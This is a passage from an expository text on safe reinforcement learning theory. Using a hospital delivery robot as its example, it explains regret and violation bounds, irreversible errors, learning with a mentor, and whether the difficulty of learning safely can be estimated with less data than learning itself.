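### What the complexity guarantees

Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration or SVAE, treats every action as safe until its data show otherwise. It rules out an action once even a low estimate of that action's harm is above τ, or once the action has led to a state where it has ruled out everything. Up to logarithms, its regret over K runs of H steps is very likely to be at most of order

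√(S·A·H·V) + S·√(A·H³·min(K, 𝒞)) + S²·A·H².

The first term comes from randomness in the rewards, and V measures their total variance along safe paths. The second comes from finding out which actions are unsafe, and the third is a fixed amount from the start of learning. Again up to logarithmic factors, SVAE takes unsafe actions in at most on the order of 𝒞 runs, however long it goes on learning. A robot that makes 50 runs a day takes 400 days to make 20,000, and the hospital may have moved the laundry in that time.

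The algorithm also bounds its total violation, which is the sum, over all the actions it takes, of the amount by which expected harm exceeds τ. The bound is of order H·√(S·A·K) + S²·A·H². If every action that exceeds τ does so by at least g, the first term becomes S·A·H/g and the total hardly grows with the number of runs.

No algorithm can avoid depending on 𝒞. Zuo and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an environment where its expected regret is at least of order

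√(S·A·H·K·v) + √(S·A·H·min(K, 𝒞)),

where v is approximately the largest variance in a run's total reward under any safe policy. For the second part, they hide one safe action among many unsafe ones in each of several states. The learner can find it only by trying, and each wrong try loses reward.

The proof of this lower bound covers values of 𝒞 only up to S·A·H/64, so a complexity of 20,000 is covered only if S·A·H is at least 1.28 million. The part of the upper bound that contains 𝒞 is also larger than the matching part of the lower bound by a factor of H√S, which is 200 for an environment with 100 states and runs of 20 steps. The complexity certainly matters, but the upper bound could badly overstate the regret in a given hospital.

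A separate result is more useful for the lift. Zuo and colleagues prove that, in environments with a simple branching structure, ruling out an unsafe action takes at least (κ/32)·log(1/(2δ)) tries on average, where δ is the permitted chance of a mistake. With κ = 20,000 and δ = 5%, the minimum average is about 1,400 rides, of which about 14 end in the basement.

### Rare dangers and severe dangers

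A danger gets a high score if it is rare or only slightly over the limit. If the lift went to the basement on every second ride, the score would be 400 instead of 20,000. If it went there once in 10,000 rides, the score would be two million. If both ways out of the basement were 0.4 over the limit instead of 0.1, the score would fall from 20,000 to 1,250, because severe harm is easier to recognise.

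Zuo and colleagues tested this in a small environment with the same structure. One action was safe and earned 0.4 points. The other earned 0.5 but sometimes led to a dead end with two harmful actions. They ran SVAE for 10,000 runs, 20 times in each version. These are four of the versions:

| Chance of the dead end | Cost gap there | 𝒞 | Tries of the unsafe action | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
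| 0.40 | 0.20 | 125 | 117 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 932 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 111 | 127 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1,057 | 21.4 |

When the dead end was eight times rarer, the learner needed about eight times as many tries, but the total violation didn't change because it took about 46 visits to the dead end either way. Making the harm milder increased both the tries and the total violation, because the learner took so much longer to detect it.

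The number of tries is very close to 𝒞, partly because Zuo and colleagues tuned the algorithm by shrinking its allowance for error in its harm estimates to 17% of the width their theorems require. At full width, it would need roughly 35 times as many observations. The ratios between the rows are therefore better evidence than the match itself.

Rare dangers make safety harder to learn than severe ones do. A slight excess over the safety limit also takes a long time to detect, but missing it does little damage per try. Missing a rare danger can be much worse, and dangers can be arbitrarily rare.

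𝒞 is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the learning will do. In the plant room with two unmarked switches, suppose that cutting the power to intensive care counts as a harm of 1 and that the limit is 0.01. One flick is enough to identify the dangerous switch, so it scores 1.02, almost the lowest score an unsafe action can have, even though that flick cuts the power to intensive care.

The score is also far too high for actions that rarely cause an accident. Suppose a route injures someone once in 1,000 trips and the limit is once in 2,000. The cost gap is 0.0005, so the route scores four million. But 16,000 trips would injure about 16 people, compared with eight on a route at the limit, and that difference is already two standard errors. The formula 1/(cost gap)² fits harms that happen about half the time, which is the case Zuo and colleagues use to prove that so many tries are necessary.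 When accidents are rare, outcomes vary much less, so fewer tries are needed.

### When a safety limit makes learning easier

A harm limit is an extra thing to learn, but Zuo and colleagues point out that it can also make learning easier by ruling out actions with unpredictable results. The previous section's erratic lift is equally likely to stop at a floor worth 10 points or one worth nothing, so the reward has a variance of 25. If the limit rules out that lift and leaves only a ramp to a single floor, the variance is zero, and the robot no longer needs many trips to estimate the average reward.

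For any safe policy, they prove that the variance from random moves is at most

¼ × (value spread)² × (number of random moves),

where the value spread is the largest difference in future reward between the places one move might lead, and the number of random moves is the most that any safe path contains. For the lift, this gives ¼ × 10² × 1 = 25. They also build a chain of n junctions in which the rewards and the possible moves never change. By changing only which actions are harmful, they can set the variance to 0, ¼, ½ and so on up to n/4.

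If no safe policy has any variance, the first term of the regret bound disappears and regret hardly grows in the long run. In practice, the benefit may be small. In one test, Zuo and colleagues compared SVAE with a version that always assumed the worst possible variance. Over 10,000 runs, SVAE's regret was lower by about half a point, equivalent to five wrong choices. Low variance also doesn't help a learner find the limit. In the dead-end experiment, every safe policy had zero variance, but the learner still took the unsafe action as many as 1,057 times on average.

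### Assumptions that real deployments break

Both measures support the first premise, that some definite property determines the difficulty. But the proofs cover learners in much easier conditions than those a robot would face in a hospital.

The most dangerous assumption is that the learner observes harm. SVAE receives a harm reading after every action, but a hospital robot may depend on staff to report that it got in the way, and busy staff don't report everything. If they report one incident in five, each way out of the basement appears to cause trouble 12% of the time instead of 60%. That is well under the 50% limit, so SVAE would keep using the lift forever. Other harm appears late and somewhere else, as when a delayed blood sample leads to a late diagnosis, and more data doesn't fix this problem or the underreporting.

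The theorems also assume few enough states to list in a table. Even with 1,000 states, 5 actions and runs of 100 steps, the S²·A·H² term in the regret bound is 50 billion. Since a run can lose at most 100 points, the bound is no lower than the worst possible loss until the robot has completed at least 500 million runs. A neural network might do far better, but neither measure accounts for its ability to generalise.

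Zuo and colleagues allow violations during learning and limit only their total, because SVAE has to take an action to find out that it is unsafe. In one test, on a five-by-five grid with noisy rewards and unreliable movement, SVAE's average violation per run fell from 0.38 in the first 500 runs to 0.05 in the last 500, so it was still breaking the limit after nearly 10,000 runs. Its total regret was −2,406. Regret can be negative because a learner that breaks the limit can earn more than the best safe policy, so regret alone is a misleading measure of safe learning. Violations during learning are probably tolerable for a delivery robot that interrupts nurses too often in its first month, but not for one that carries oxygen up a ramp.

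Under the definition of the safe subgraph, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a dead end, even one in a billion. In a real building, a fire alarm might lock the doors around the robot at any moment, so almost every action could lead to one. Taken literally, the definition would then leave no safe policy, but the theorems assume that one exists. A hospital would have to decide which chances are small enough to ignore, and 𝒞 would depend on that decision.

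Finally, Zuo and colleagues' learner starts every run in the same state, however badly the previous run went. A robot that falls down a stairwell isn't reset, and its learning may end there.

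## When errors cannot be undone

A robot that has fallen down a stairwell has made an *irreversible error* because it can neither return to its former position nor make up the loss. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to do well in general environments by exploring at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot starts work in a lobby with a blue door and a green door. In hospital A, the blue door leads to a loading bay, where the robot earns one point a minute from then on, and the green door leads to a stairwell, where it never earns anything again. In hospital B, the destinations are swapped. The two hospitals look identical from the lobby.

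If the robot picks the blue door with probability p, then over T minutes it loses (1 − p)·T points on average in hospital A and p·T in hospital B. The two losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Waiting in the lobby loses T points in both hospitals. A better algorithm can't help, because the robot has the same data in both hospitals until it opens a door. Kosoy uses an equivalent pair of environments to show that every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

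The same argument applies to measuring difficulty. In a third hospital, C, both doors lead to loading bays, so there is no danger and nothing to learn. From the lobby, a robot sees the same thing in C as it would in A or B, so until it opens a door it cannot determine whether the hospital is harmless or could end its working life. For a learner that relies on its own trials, the second premise (that measuring causes less harm than learning) is therefore false in this case.

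The argument holds only if the hospitals match in everything the robot can observe or already knows, and real hospitals may not. A sign on the door or a floor plan is enough to defeat it. The argument is also only about the worse of two cases. If nine in ten blue doors were safe, robots that always chose blue would do well on average, although a tenth of them would be lost.

It also does not prove that difficulty is unknowable. Hospitals A and B are mirror images, so the diameter, the safety margin and every other measure that ignores door colour are the same in both. A manager who knew that the building was either A or B would know exactly how hard it was to learn safely, but not which door to open.

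### Asking a mentor

A porter who knows the building can resolve the uncertainty with one answer. Hospitals A and B are therefore about as easy as an environment can be, if difficulty is measured by the number of questions needed.

Plaut and colleagues built their theory of catastrophe on this idea. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, in which case it takes the mentor's action. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, if none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T rounds is then the product of the payoffs:

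μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The learner never sees these payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The learner's regret is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds, minus the logarithm of its own chance. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the learner's is 98%, the regret is about 0.01.

The usual standard in learning, that average regret per round approaches zero, is far too weak when errors cannot be undone. Suppose a robot will make T trips, and its risk of killing someone on each trip is 1/√T. Over 10,000 trips, the risk is 1% per trip and the expected number of fatal trips is about 100. Over a million trips, the risk falls to 0.1% per trip, but the expected number rises to 1,000. For the total risk to shrink as T grows, the risk per trip has to fall faster than 1/T. A robot that makes 10,000 trips with a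 one-in-a-million risk on each has a total risk of about 1%.

Total regret can't fall during a run, because catastrophes can't be undone. It can still be lower over a long run than over a short one, because the designer sets the robot's caution in advance for the planned number of trips. A robot meant for a million trips has to be stricter from the first day about which situations it treats as familiar than one meant for a thousand.

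### Why a few questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues' negative theorem covers learners whose rate of asking falls towards zero. Suppose the robot can take either the lift or the ramp, and only the weight of the load, as a fraction of the maximum, matters. Suppose also that the possible weights are divided into narrow bands. In each band, one route is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, but the safe route varies between bands without any pattern.

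An answer about one band is no help with the others. If there are far more bands than questions, the robot has to guess in most of them, and about half of its guesses are wrong. The risk from each wrong guess is small, because the theorem lets risk change only gradually with weight, but the guesses add up. By Plaut and colleagues' rough calculation, the total regret is about

(L/8) × √(T/Q),

where Q is the number of questions and L is the most that risk can change per unit of distance between situations. With L = 1, a robot that asks on one trip in 100 has a regret of 1.25, which gives it a 29% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it asks on one trip in 10,000, the chance is about four in a million. The mentor in this example never causes a catastrophe at all.

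### Littlestone dimension

The robot in that example fails because the mentor's policy has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem therefore covers only mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough.

*Littlestone dimension* is one measure of how simple a class is. It is defined by a game in which a learner predicts the mentor's action in one situation after another and finds out the right answer each time. An opponent picks the situations to cause as many errors as possible, but the answers must always fit at least one policy in the class. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the number of errors the best learner makes against the best opponent.

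Suppose each load weighs a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 15, and the mentor uses the lift for every load above some cut-off weight, which gives 16 possible cut-offs. A learner that predicts by majority vote among the remaining cut-offs eliminates at least half of them with each error, so it makes at most four errors, and d = 4. If the robot weighs loads to the nearest gram, d rises only to 13. If weight can be any real number, d is infinite, because the opponent can always find a weight between the remaining cut-offs.

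Plaut and colleagues also cover that last case, if situations arrive with some randomness, so that an opponent can't keep choosing the exact weight that causes trouble. Under this assumption, they allow classes with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1.

### How the algorithm works

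The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each one a weight. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it makes a spot check. It asks the mentor, lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently, and continues with a candidate that agrees with the mentor as far as possible.
2. In all other rounds, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights.
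3. It searches its stored situations for the most similar one in which the mentor took the action that the candidate proposes.
4. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new example.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Spot checks keep errors rare, and asking the mentor about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each error. That limit depends on local generalisation, the assumption that if the learner uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot in the same place. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the learner needs a way of describing X-rays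 in which the two cases are far apart.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version with arithmetic that is easy to follow. In the cut-off example with d = 13 and L = 1, the algorithm makes about 32,000 spot checks over a million rounds and treats a situation as familiar if it lies within 0.001 of a stored one. It makes at most about 411 errors on average, each of which adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.41. Over 100 million rounds, the limit on errors rises to 1,300, but each adds at most 0.0001, so the limit on the total falls to 0.13. The share of rounds with a spot check also falls, from about 3% to 1%.

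### When actions change what comes next

A robot that stays in its cupboard may avoid every catastrophe but deliver nothing. The 2025 extension therefore adds rewards. It also lets the robot's actions determine which situations it faces next, with no resets.

The extension also defines regret more strictly than much earlier work. It runs the mentor separately from the same starting point, so if the mentor reaches the loading bay and the robot ends up in the stairwell, the robot's regret is nearly the full T points. Some researchers instead compare the learner with a good policy only in the states the learner reaches. By that definition, a robot in the stairwell adds no regret, since no policy could earn anything there.

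The proof works because a small risk of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor can reduce the total reward by only a small share. If the extra risk over the whole run is at most R, and each round gives at most one point, regret is at most (T + 1)·R. The average loss goes to zero, but slowly. In the cut-off example, the guarantee allows an average loss of 41% of the maximum reward over a million rounds and 13% over 100 million.

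The number of measurements needed to describe a situation, n, makes a huge difference. Leaving out constant factors, the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)):

| Measurements per situation (n) | Questions in a million rounds | Rounds before the robot asks only one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |

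A hospital robot needs many more than ten measurements to describe a corridor full of people. The theorem proves that a learner can become self-sufficient in an environment with fatal errors, but its bound on how long this takes is not useful for a hospital.

### The number of questions as a measure

These results suggest measuring the difficulty of an environment by how many questions a mentor must answer before the learner can act safely alone. Answering a question takes the mentor's time but need not harm anyone. This measure also gives sensible results for the two doors, where counting trials is useless.

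A hospital may be able to estimate the number of questions without moving the robot. It could record a month of porters' decisions, run the algorithm on the records and count the questions it generates. The algorithm receives no information about payoffs, so its questions would be the same whether errors are fatal or harmless. However, the records would cover only situations that porters get into, and the robot's own errors could lead it into others.

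The count must also be reported with a level of risk. Under the extension's bounds, keeping the extra risk below r takes about L·ε·T·d/r spot checks, where ε is the distance within which a situation counts as familiar. The designer chooses r, ε and T, and d can be worked out before deployment from the class of mentor policies. But L depends on how abruptly danger changes between similar situations in that hospital, and the hospital can't learn it from the mentor's answers. The algorithm can run without a value for L, but the hospital then can't tell how safe the result is.

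Even d is known only if the class is known, and the class depends on what the hospital assumes about how a porter decides. Suppose a porter chooses between the lift and the ramp using some of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the load is heavy and whether visiting hours have started. If the hospital assumes nothing about how the porter uses them, the class contains every possible rule and d is 2²⁰, or about a million, one error for every possible situation. If it assumes that the choice depends on a single fact, the class contains only 40 rules, two for each fact, and d is at most 5.

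Data can refute such an assumption but can't confirm it. If the porter's answers contradict all 40 rules, the class was wrong. But even if they fit one of the rules for a year, the porter may still do something different the first time there is smoke in the corridor. A hospital with no record of smoke can't tell whether the porter would, which is the same problem as with the two doors.

The extension assumes that some policy in the class reproduces the mentor's answers exactly. But real mentors may not follow any fixed policy. Two porters have different habits, and a porter makes different choices when tired. Without the exact-match assumption, the usual error bounds grow as √T, which is too fast for the final theorem.

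The mentor also has to be safe, since the learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody should deploy a system in an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe. That seems right for a robot that carries oxygen, but it means this method can't be used to improve on people in applications where people are themselves dangerous.

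### Bayesian mentors and pessimists

Kosoy's earlier method uses a finite list of N hypotheses instead of similarity between situations. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise, it lets the advisor decide.

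This works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in any state. If the advisor opens the blue door, the learner can discard every hypothesis in which the blue door is a trap. The learner can also end up outperforming the advisor, while Plaut and colleagues' learner has no such guarantee.

Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the number of decisions handed to the advisor grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and as the fourth root of the planning horizon. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore raises the bound only tenfold, but adding hypotheses can make it very large. With 20 doors that might each be safe or a trap, N is about a million and N^1.5 is about a billion, although 20 questions would be enough to identify the safe doors if the advisor walked through every safe door. The bound can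 be computed in advance, but it may be far above the number of questions actually needed. It also holds only if the true hypothesis is one of the N.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a countably infinite list of possible worlds. Its learner takes the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold β, say 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to let a mentor act instead, it draws one possible world and one possible mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the real mentor act if the possible mentor would do better in that world than the cautious plan's worst case by more than a random margin.

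Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero and that the learner eventually does at least about as well as the mentor would from the same position. Their most unusual result is that, for any event in a broad class chosen beforehand, a high enough β makes it very likely that the learner will never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to list the disasters or describe them to the learner. But the guarantee stops covering an event once it has happened, so if a porter has already wedged a fire door open, the learner might do the same.

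This is a poor basis for measuring difficulty, because it gives no rate at which the questions become rarer. The calculation is also intractable in general. A forum post with the same title, which describes the design informally, adds that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting. The post's author is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe.

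### Without a mentor

If no mentor is available, a natural measure is the number of unsafe actions the learner tries before it has discarded them all. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, call this the *handicap*. It resembles the safety identification complexity, but applies to a simpler problem with a row of machines, each of which works or fails each time someone uses it.

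If only flawless machines count as safe, the learner can discard a machine the first time it fails. On average, this takes 100 tries for a machine that fails once in 100 uses and 10,000 tries for one that fails once in 10,000. Each machine causes exactly one failure before the learner discards it, but that low count is not reassuring if the failure is a death.

Castellano and colleagues also study a looser standard, where a machine is safe if it works at least a fraction μ of the time. After each use, the learner compares how well the results fit a success rate of μ with how well they fit a slightly higher rate, μ + ε. It discards the machine once the lower rate fits at least 1/α times better. On average, this takes at most

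1 + log(1/α) / D

tries per unsafe machine, where D measures how quickly data distinguish the two rates. With μ = 90%, ε = 5 percentage points and α = 0.1, the limit is about 112 tries. With ε = 2 points, it is about 910. The price is that the learner may wrongly discard up to a tenth, on average, of the machines that work at least μ + ε of the time.

Someone can calculate this limit before trying any machine, as the second premise requires. In Castellano and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 machines, the learner eventually discarded every unsafe machine, most of them in fewer tries than the limit. But a machine that fails remains available until the learner discards it, and a failure never stops the learner from trying the others. The handicap therefore measures the difficulty of learning from repeated, survivable harm. The first trials of a drug in people raise the same problem, because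 a failure can injure or kill someone.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) deal with losses of unlimited size by letting the learner do nothing. The learner has a policy that works in familiar conditions, and in each new situation it can either use the policy or do nothing. Using the policy earns at most one point but can lose any amount, while doing nothing earns zero. The learner divides the situations near the familiar ones into small cells and tries the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there. Far from familiar situations, it always does nothing.

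One part of the bound on regret is T × P(distance ≥ log T), the expected number of situations too unfamiliar for the robot to risk acting in. If 3% of 10,000 situations are more than 9.2 units from the familiar ones, the robot misses up to 300 chances to earn a point. A hospital could estimate this number without letting the robot act, by having a porter push its sensors along the corridors on a trolley. The estimate would show how often the robot will meet unfamiliar situations, but not whether they are dangerous.

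Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret will approach zero, because the robot can't find out whether its policy works there without risking a huge loss. Their model treats a loss as irreparable only for a run of a given length, so a long enough run can make up for any loss. This assumption is reasonable for a broken robot but not for a patient's death.

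## Whether difficulty can be estimated with less data than learning takes

To decide whether to deploy a robot, a hospital needs a few facts, such as whether the robot can do the job safely at all, how well it could eventually do it and how long it would take to learn. It doesn't need the best policy yet. The second premise, that these facts take less data to find than the policy, holds for some of them but not all. It seems plausible because each fact is a yes, a no or a single number, while a policy is a rule for every state. Even when finding a fact takes less data, it can do more harm than learning the policy.

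### Whether any safe action exists

Most methods for learning under a harm limit assume that some safe policy exists. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* that this is a strong assumption when nobody yet understands the environment's risks, and they work out how much data it takes to check it.

In their model, d numbers describe each action. For a robot, these might be its speed, its load and the width of the corridor. Each action gets a score on each harm limit, and a positive score means that the action stays within that limit. The average score is a weighted sum of the d numbers, but the tester doesn't know the weights and sees only noisy scores. The *signal level* is

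Γ = max over actions of (min over limits of the average score).

The tester has to determine whether Γ is positive or negative. If Γ is positive, some action satisfies every limit with at least Γ to spare, so Γ is the safety margin of a single-step task. If Γ is negative, every action violates some limit by at least |Γ|.

At each step, the test considers every set of weights that still fits the data and picks the action that looks safest under the most favourable set. It tries that action and adds the score on the most doubtful limit to a running total. If the total rises above a boundary that allows for noise, the answer is yes, and if it falls equally far below zero, the answer is no. This takes about d²/Γ² trials on average, ignoring logarithms, and adding more limits hardly changes the number. In the worst case, any reliable test needs at least on the order of d/Γ² trials. With d = 10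 and Γ = 0.2, these come to 2,500 and 250 trials, leaving out constants.

Confirming that a safe action exists can take far less data than finding the best one, because it depends only on the safest action, which may be well inside the limits. The best action is usually close to a limit, where it is hard to tell safe from unsafe. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a company that wants as much work as possible from a crowd of online workers, subject to a quality standard. If the standard is 70%, confirming that a worker with an average of 95% meets it takes on the order of 1/0.25² = 16 jobs, while a worker with an average of 71% takes 1/0.01² = 10,000. The company needs only the first worker to know that the standard is achievable, but it probably has to hire some workers like the second to get the most work done. The best known method for finding a safe action within ε of the best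 takes about d²/ε² trials. With d = 10 and ε = 0.02, that is 250,000 trials, a hundred times the 2,500 needed to confirm that a safe action exists.

Confirming that no worker meets the standard can take more jobs than confirming that one does, because the company has to rule out every worker. If one worker's results give no information about another's and the company wants to be almost certain, confirming one good worker takes at least about 2·log(1/δ)/Γ² jobs, where δ is the permitted chance of error. Ruling out all the workers takes the corresponding number of jobs for each one. If 20 workers are all ten points below the standard, that is 20 times as many jobs as it takes to confirm one worker ten points above it. This comparison slightly understates the jobs needed to reach a yes, since the company also has to find the good worker. The lower bound of d/Γ² includes the jobs used in that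 search.

The asymmetry reverses if the question is whether anything dangerous exists. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) studies this question, which arises in diagnosing diseases and machine failures. Finding one bad option is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires ruling out every option, such as every route in a hospital.

Gangrade and colleagues' test may try any action, including unsafe ones. If safe actions exist, the test tends to move towards them because it favours actions with high scores. If none exist, every trial breaks a limit by at least |Γ| on average. With Γ = −0.2, a test of 2,500 trials would cause at least 500 units of harm above the limits to establish that the hospital should not use the robot.

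### How well the best policy could do

Even if a robot can work safely, its best possible performance might be too low to justify deploying it. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong, Valiant and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it is sometimes possible to estimate how good the best policy is without finding it.

In this setting, the robot sees d measurements of its situation, picks one of K actions and receives a reward. The average reward of each action is a constant plus a weighted sum of the measurements, with different weights for each action. A learner normally has to estimate all the weights, which takes at least d observations.

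Kong and colleagues avoid estimating the weights by assuming that the measurements follow a Gaussian distribution. The average rewards of the K actions are then jointly Gaussian, so the value of always picking the best action depends only on their means, variances and covariances. With two actions, there are five of these numbers, however large d is.

To estimate one of the variances, the method takes two observations of the same action and computes

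reward 1 × reward 2 × (measurements 1 · measurements 2),

where the dot stands for the inner product, a measure of how similar the two situations are. It then averages over all pairs. If similar situations tend to give similar rewards, the average is large, which means that the reward depends strongly on the situation. The method doesn't reveal which measurements matter, but it doesn't need to. A hundred observations contain 4,950 pairs, which is roughly why it can work with far fewer than d observations.

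Ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimate takes K·√d/ε² observations, while learning a good policy takes d/ε². With 10,000 measurements (d), two actions (K) and ε = 0.1, that is 20,000 observations instead of a million. Kong and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, even one that chooses its actions based on earlier results.

The Gaussian assumption is restrictive. The method also needs to know how the measurements vary together, although a hospital could learn this by recording at least about d situations without the robot acting. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) covers many other distributions, but its bound on the data needed grows exponentially with 1/ε. In a simulation with 300 measurements and at most 100 observations, the paper's method was still much more accurate than fitting a regression and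 calculating the best value from it. The paper also gives a faster method that estimates an upper bound on the best value, though this bound can be too high by a factor of about √(log K).

These savings come entirely from the linear structure. Lee and colleagues prove that if the K actions have nothing in common, estimating the best value takes on the order of K/ε² observations, so it is no easier than finding the best action. The robot would have to check every route, because any route it skipped could be the best.

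The same method could estimate the lowest achievable harm, and therefore the safety margin, if harm were also a weighted sum of the measurements. But injuries probably don't work like this. For example, a cylinder may be perfectly stable on a trolley up to a certain slope and then roll off.

Measuring can also do more harm than learning, even though it takes less data, because both groups sample the actions evenly to make their estimates. If 30% of oxygen deliveries by the ramp injure someone, an estimate that takes 20,000 trips, half of them by the ramp, injures about 3,000 people. A learner that makes a million trips but stops using the ramp after 1,000 trips on it injures about 300.

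### Why the span can be harder to measure than the task is to learn

The bias span H can be used to predict roughly how much data a learner with a simulator will need, so a hospital that could estimate the span could plan for the learning. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* proves that no data budget calculated from the number of states, the number of actions and the span itself is always enough to estimate the span. The proof uses an environment with only three states.

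Suppose a robot moves between an old wing, a new wing and a lobby, and earns nothing while it moves or waits. It has two choices in each place:

- In the old wing, it can stay and earn 0.5 points a minute on average, or go to the lobby.
- In the new wing, it can stay and earn R points a minute on average, or go to the old wing.
- In the lobby, it can go to the old wing, or wait for a lift to the new wing, which comes with probability 1/100 each minute.

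If R is 0.499, the best policy is working in the old wing. The robot can get there in a minute from anywhere, so it loses half a point from a bad start and the span is 0.5. If R is 0.501, the best policy is working in the new wing. Starting from the old wing, the robot takes 101 minutes on average to get there and loses 0.501 points each minute, so the span is about 50.6.

Estimating the span requires finding out whether R is above or below 0.5. If the robot earns either one point or nothing each minute, telling an R of 0.499 from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about a million minutes of work in the new wing. If R is 0.4999, it takes about 100 million. The number of states, the number of actions and the span are the same in both cases, so no formula based only on them can put an upper limit on the data needed.

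Either wing is good enough for a robot that only has to get within 0.01 points a minute of the best policy, so the robot doesn't need to know which is better. With R at 0.499, the usual bound on the number of samples needed for learning, S·A·(H + 1)/ε², is about 90,000. Measuring how hard this hospital is to learn therefore takes more than ten times as much data as learning it.

Without a simulator, even a known span can be a poor guide to how long learning will take. The same paper describes environments where the span is at most S but learning takes on the order of A^(S−1)/ε steps. The robot occasionally ends up in a state it can leave only by taking one exact sequence of actions, like a storeroom with a keypad on the inside. The span is small because the best policy already includes the code.

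### Measuring the diameter

The diameter is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on rewards, so a tiny difference between two wings can't make it jump. With a simulator, about D²·S samples of each action in each state are enough for an estimate that very likely lies between D and 4D. For the corridor of ten rooms where the robot's wheels jam half the time, D is 18. With two actions, left and right, the estimate takes about 65,000 samples in total, ignoring constants and logarithms.

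Learning the task using this estimate takes about S·A·D/ε² samples, which is 36,000 for ε = 0.1 and 3.6 million for ε = 0.01. Measuring first adds relatively few samples if the hospital wants a nearly perfect policy, but it takes more samples than the learning itself if a rough policy is enough. A learner without a simulator can also estimate the diameter to within a factor of four. This takes on the order of D³·S·A steps, or about 117,000 in this corridor.

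To measure the diameter, the robot has to visit every state and try every action. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real building the robot would have to flick both switches in the plant room repeatedly. The guarantee also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other. Without a simulator, the diameter can therefore be measured only where the most serious kind of error, one that can't be undone, is impossible.

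### How long it takes to recognise a small safety margin

For learning under a harm limit, the safety margin, ζ, would be the most useful number to know in advance. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) estimates it in the first stage of a learning algorithm. One part of the algorithm searches for policies that do little harm, and another searches for the limit those policies are closest to breaking. The algorithm keeps a running total of how far harm has stayed below that limit, and this stage ends once the total is too large for chance to explain.

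The estimate is the average distance below the limit minus an allowance for error. It is very likely to be between half the true margin and the true margin. The number of runs needed is at most a constant times 1/ζ⁴, where ζ is the true margin. Stradi and colleagues note that a slightly better component would reduce this to 1/ζ². If a margin of two interruptions a day takes 1,000 runs to estimate, then by the first formula a margin of one takes 16,000 runs and a margin of a half takes 256,000. By the second formula, these margins take 4,000 and 16,000 runs.

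No method could avoid the 1/ζ². Gangrade and colleagues point out that a tester who already knew which action was safest, and which limit it came closest to breaking, would still need on the order of 1/Γ² trials to be sure the action was within that limit. If the number of interruptions a day has a standard deviation of 2, distinguishing a margin of 1 from zero by two standard errors takes 16 days, and distinguishing a margin of 0.1 from zero takes 1,600.

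The hardest environments also take the longest to recognise as hard. Strict learning, in which the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, takes data in proportion to 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin. As the margin shrinks, the data needed for an estimate that takes 1/ζ² runs grows at the same rate, but an estimate that takes 1/ζ⁴ runs could eventually need more data than learning. If the margin is exactly zero, the test may never stop.

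A test that hasn't stopped still gives information about the margin. If a margin of one would almost certainly have stopped the test within 16,000 runs, and the test is still going after that, the margin is probably less than one. A hospital could choose the smallest margin it would accept, run the test for the corresponding time, and turn the robot away if there was still no result. It wouldn't need to know how far below the acceptable level the margin was. However, the published bound on the time includes the fourth power of a constant that depends on the learning algorithm, so it is probably far longer than the test needs.

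The robot may also break the harm limits during the test. Stradi and colleagues prove that the total violation doesn't grow with how long the robot works afterwards, but their bound on it also grows as 1/ζ⁴, so the test could do the most harm in the hospitals with the least room for error.

### Learners that need no estimate

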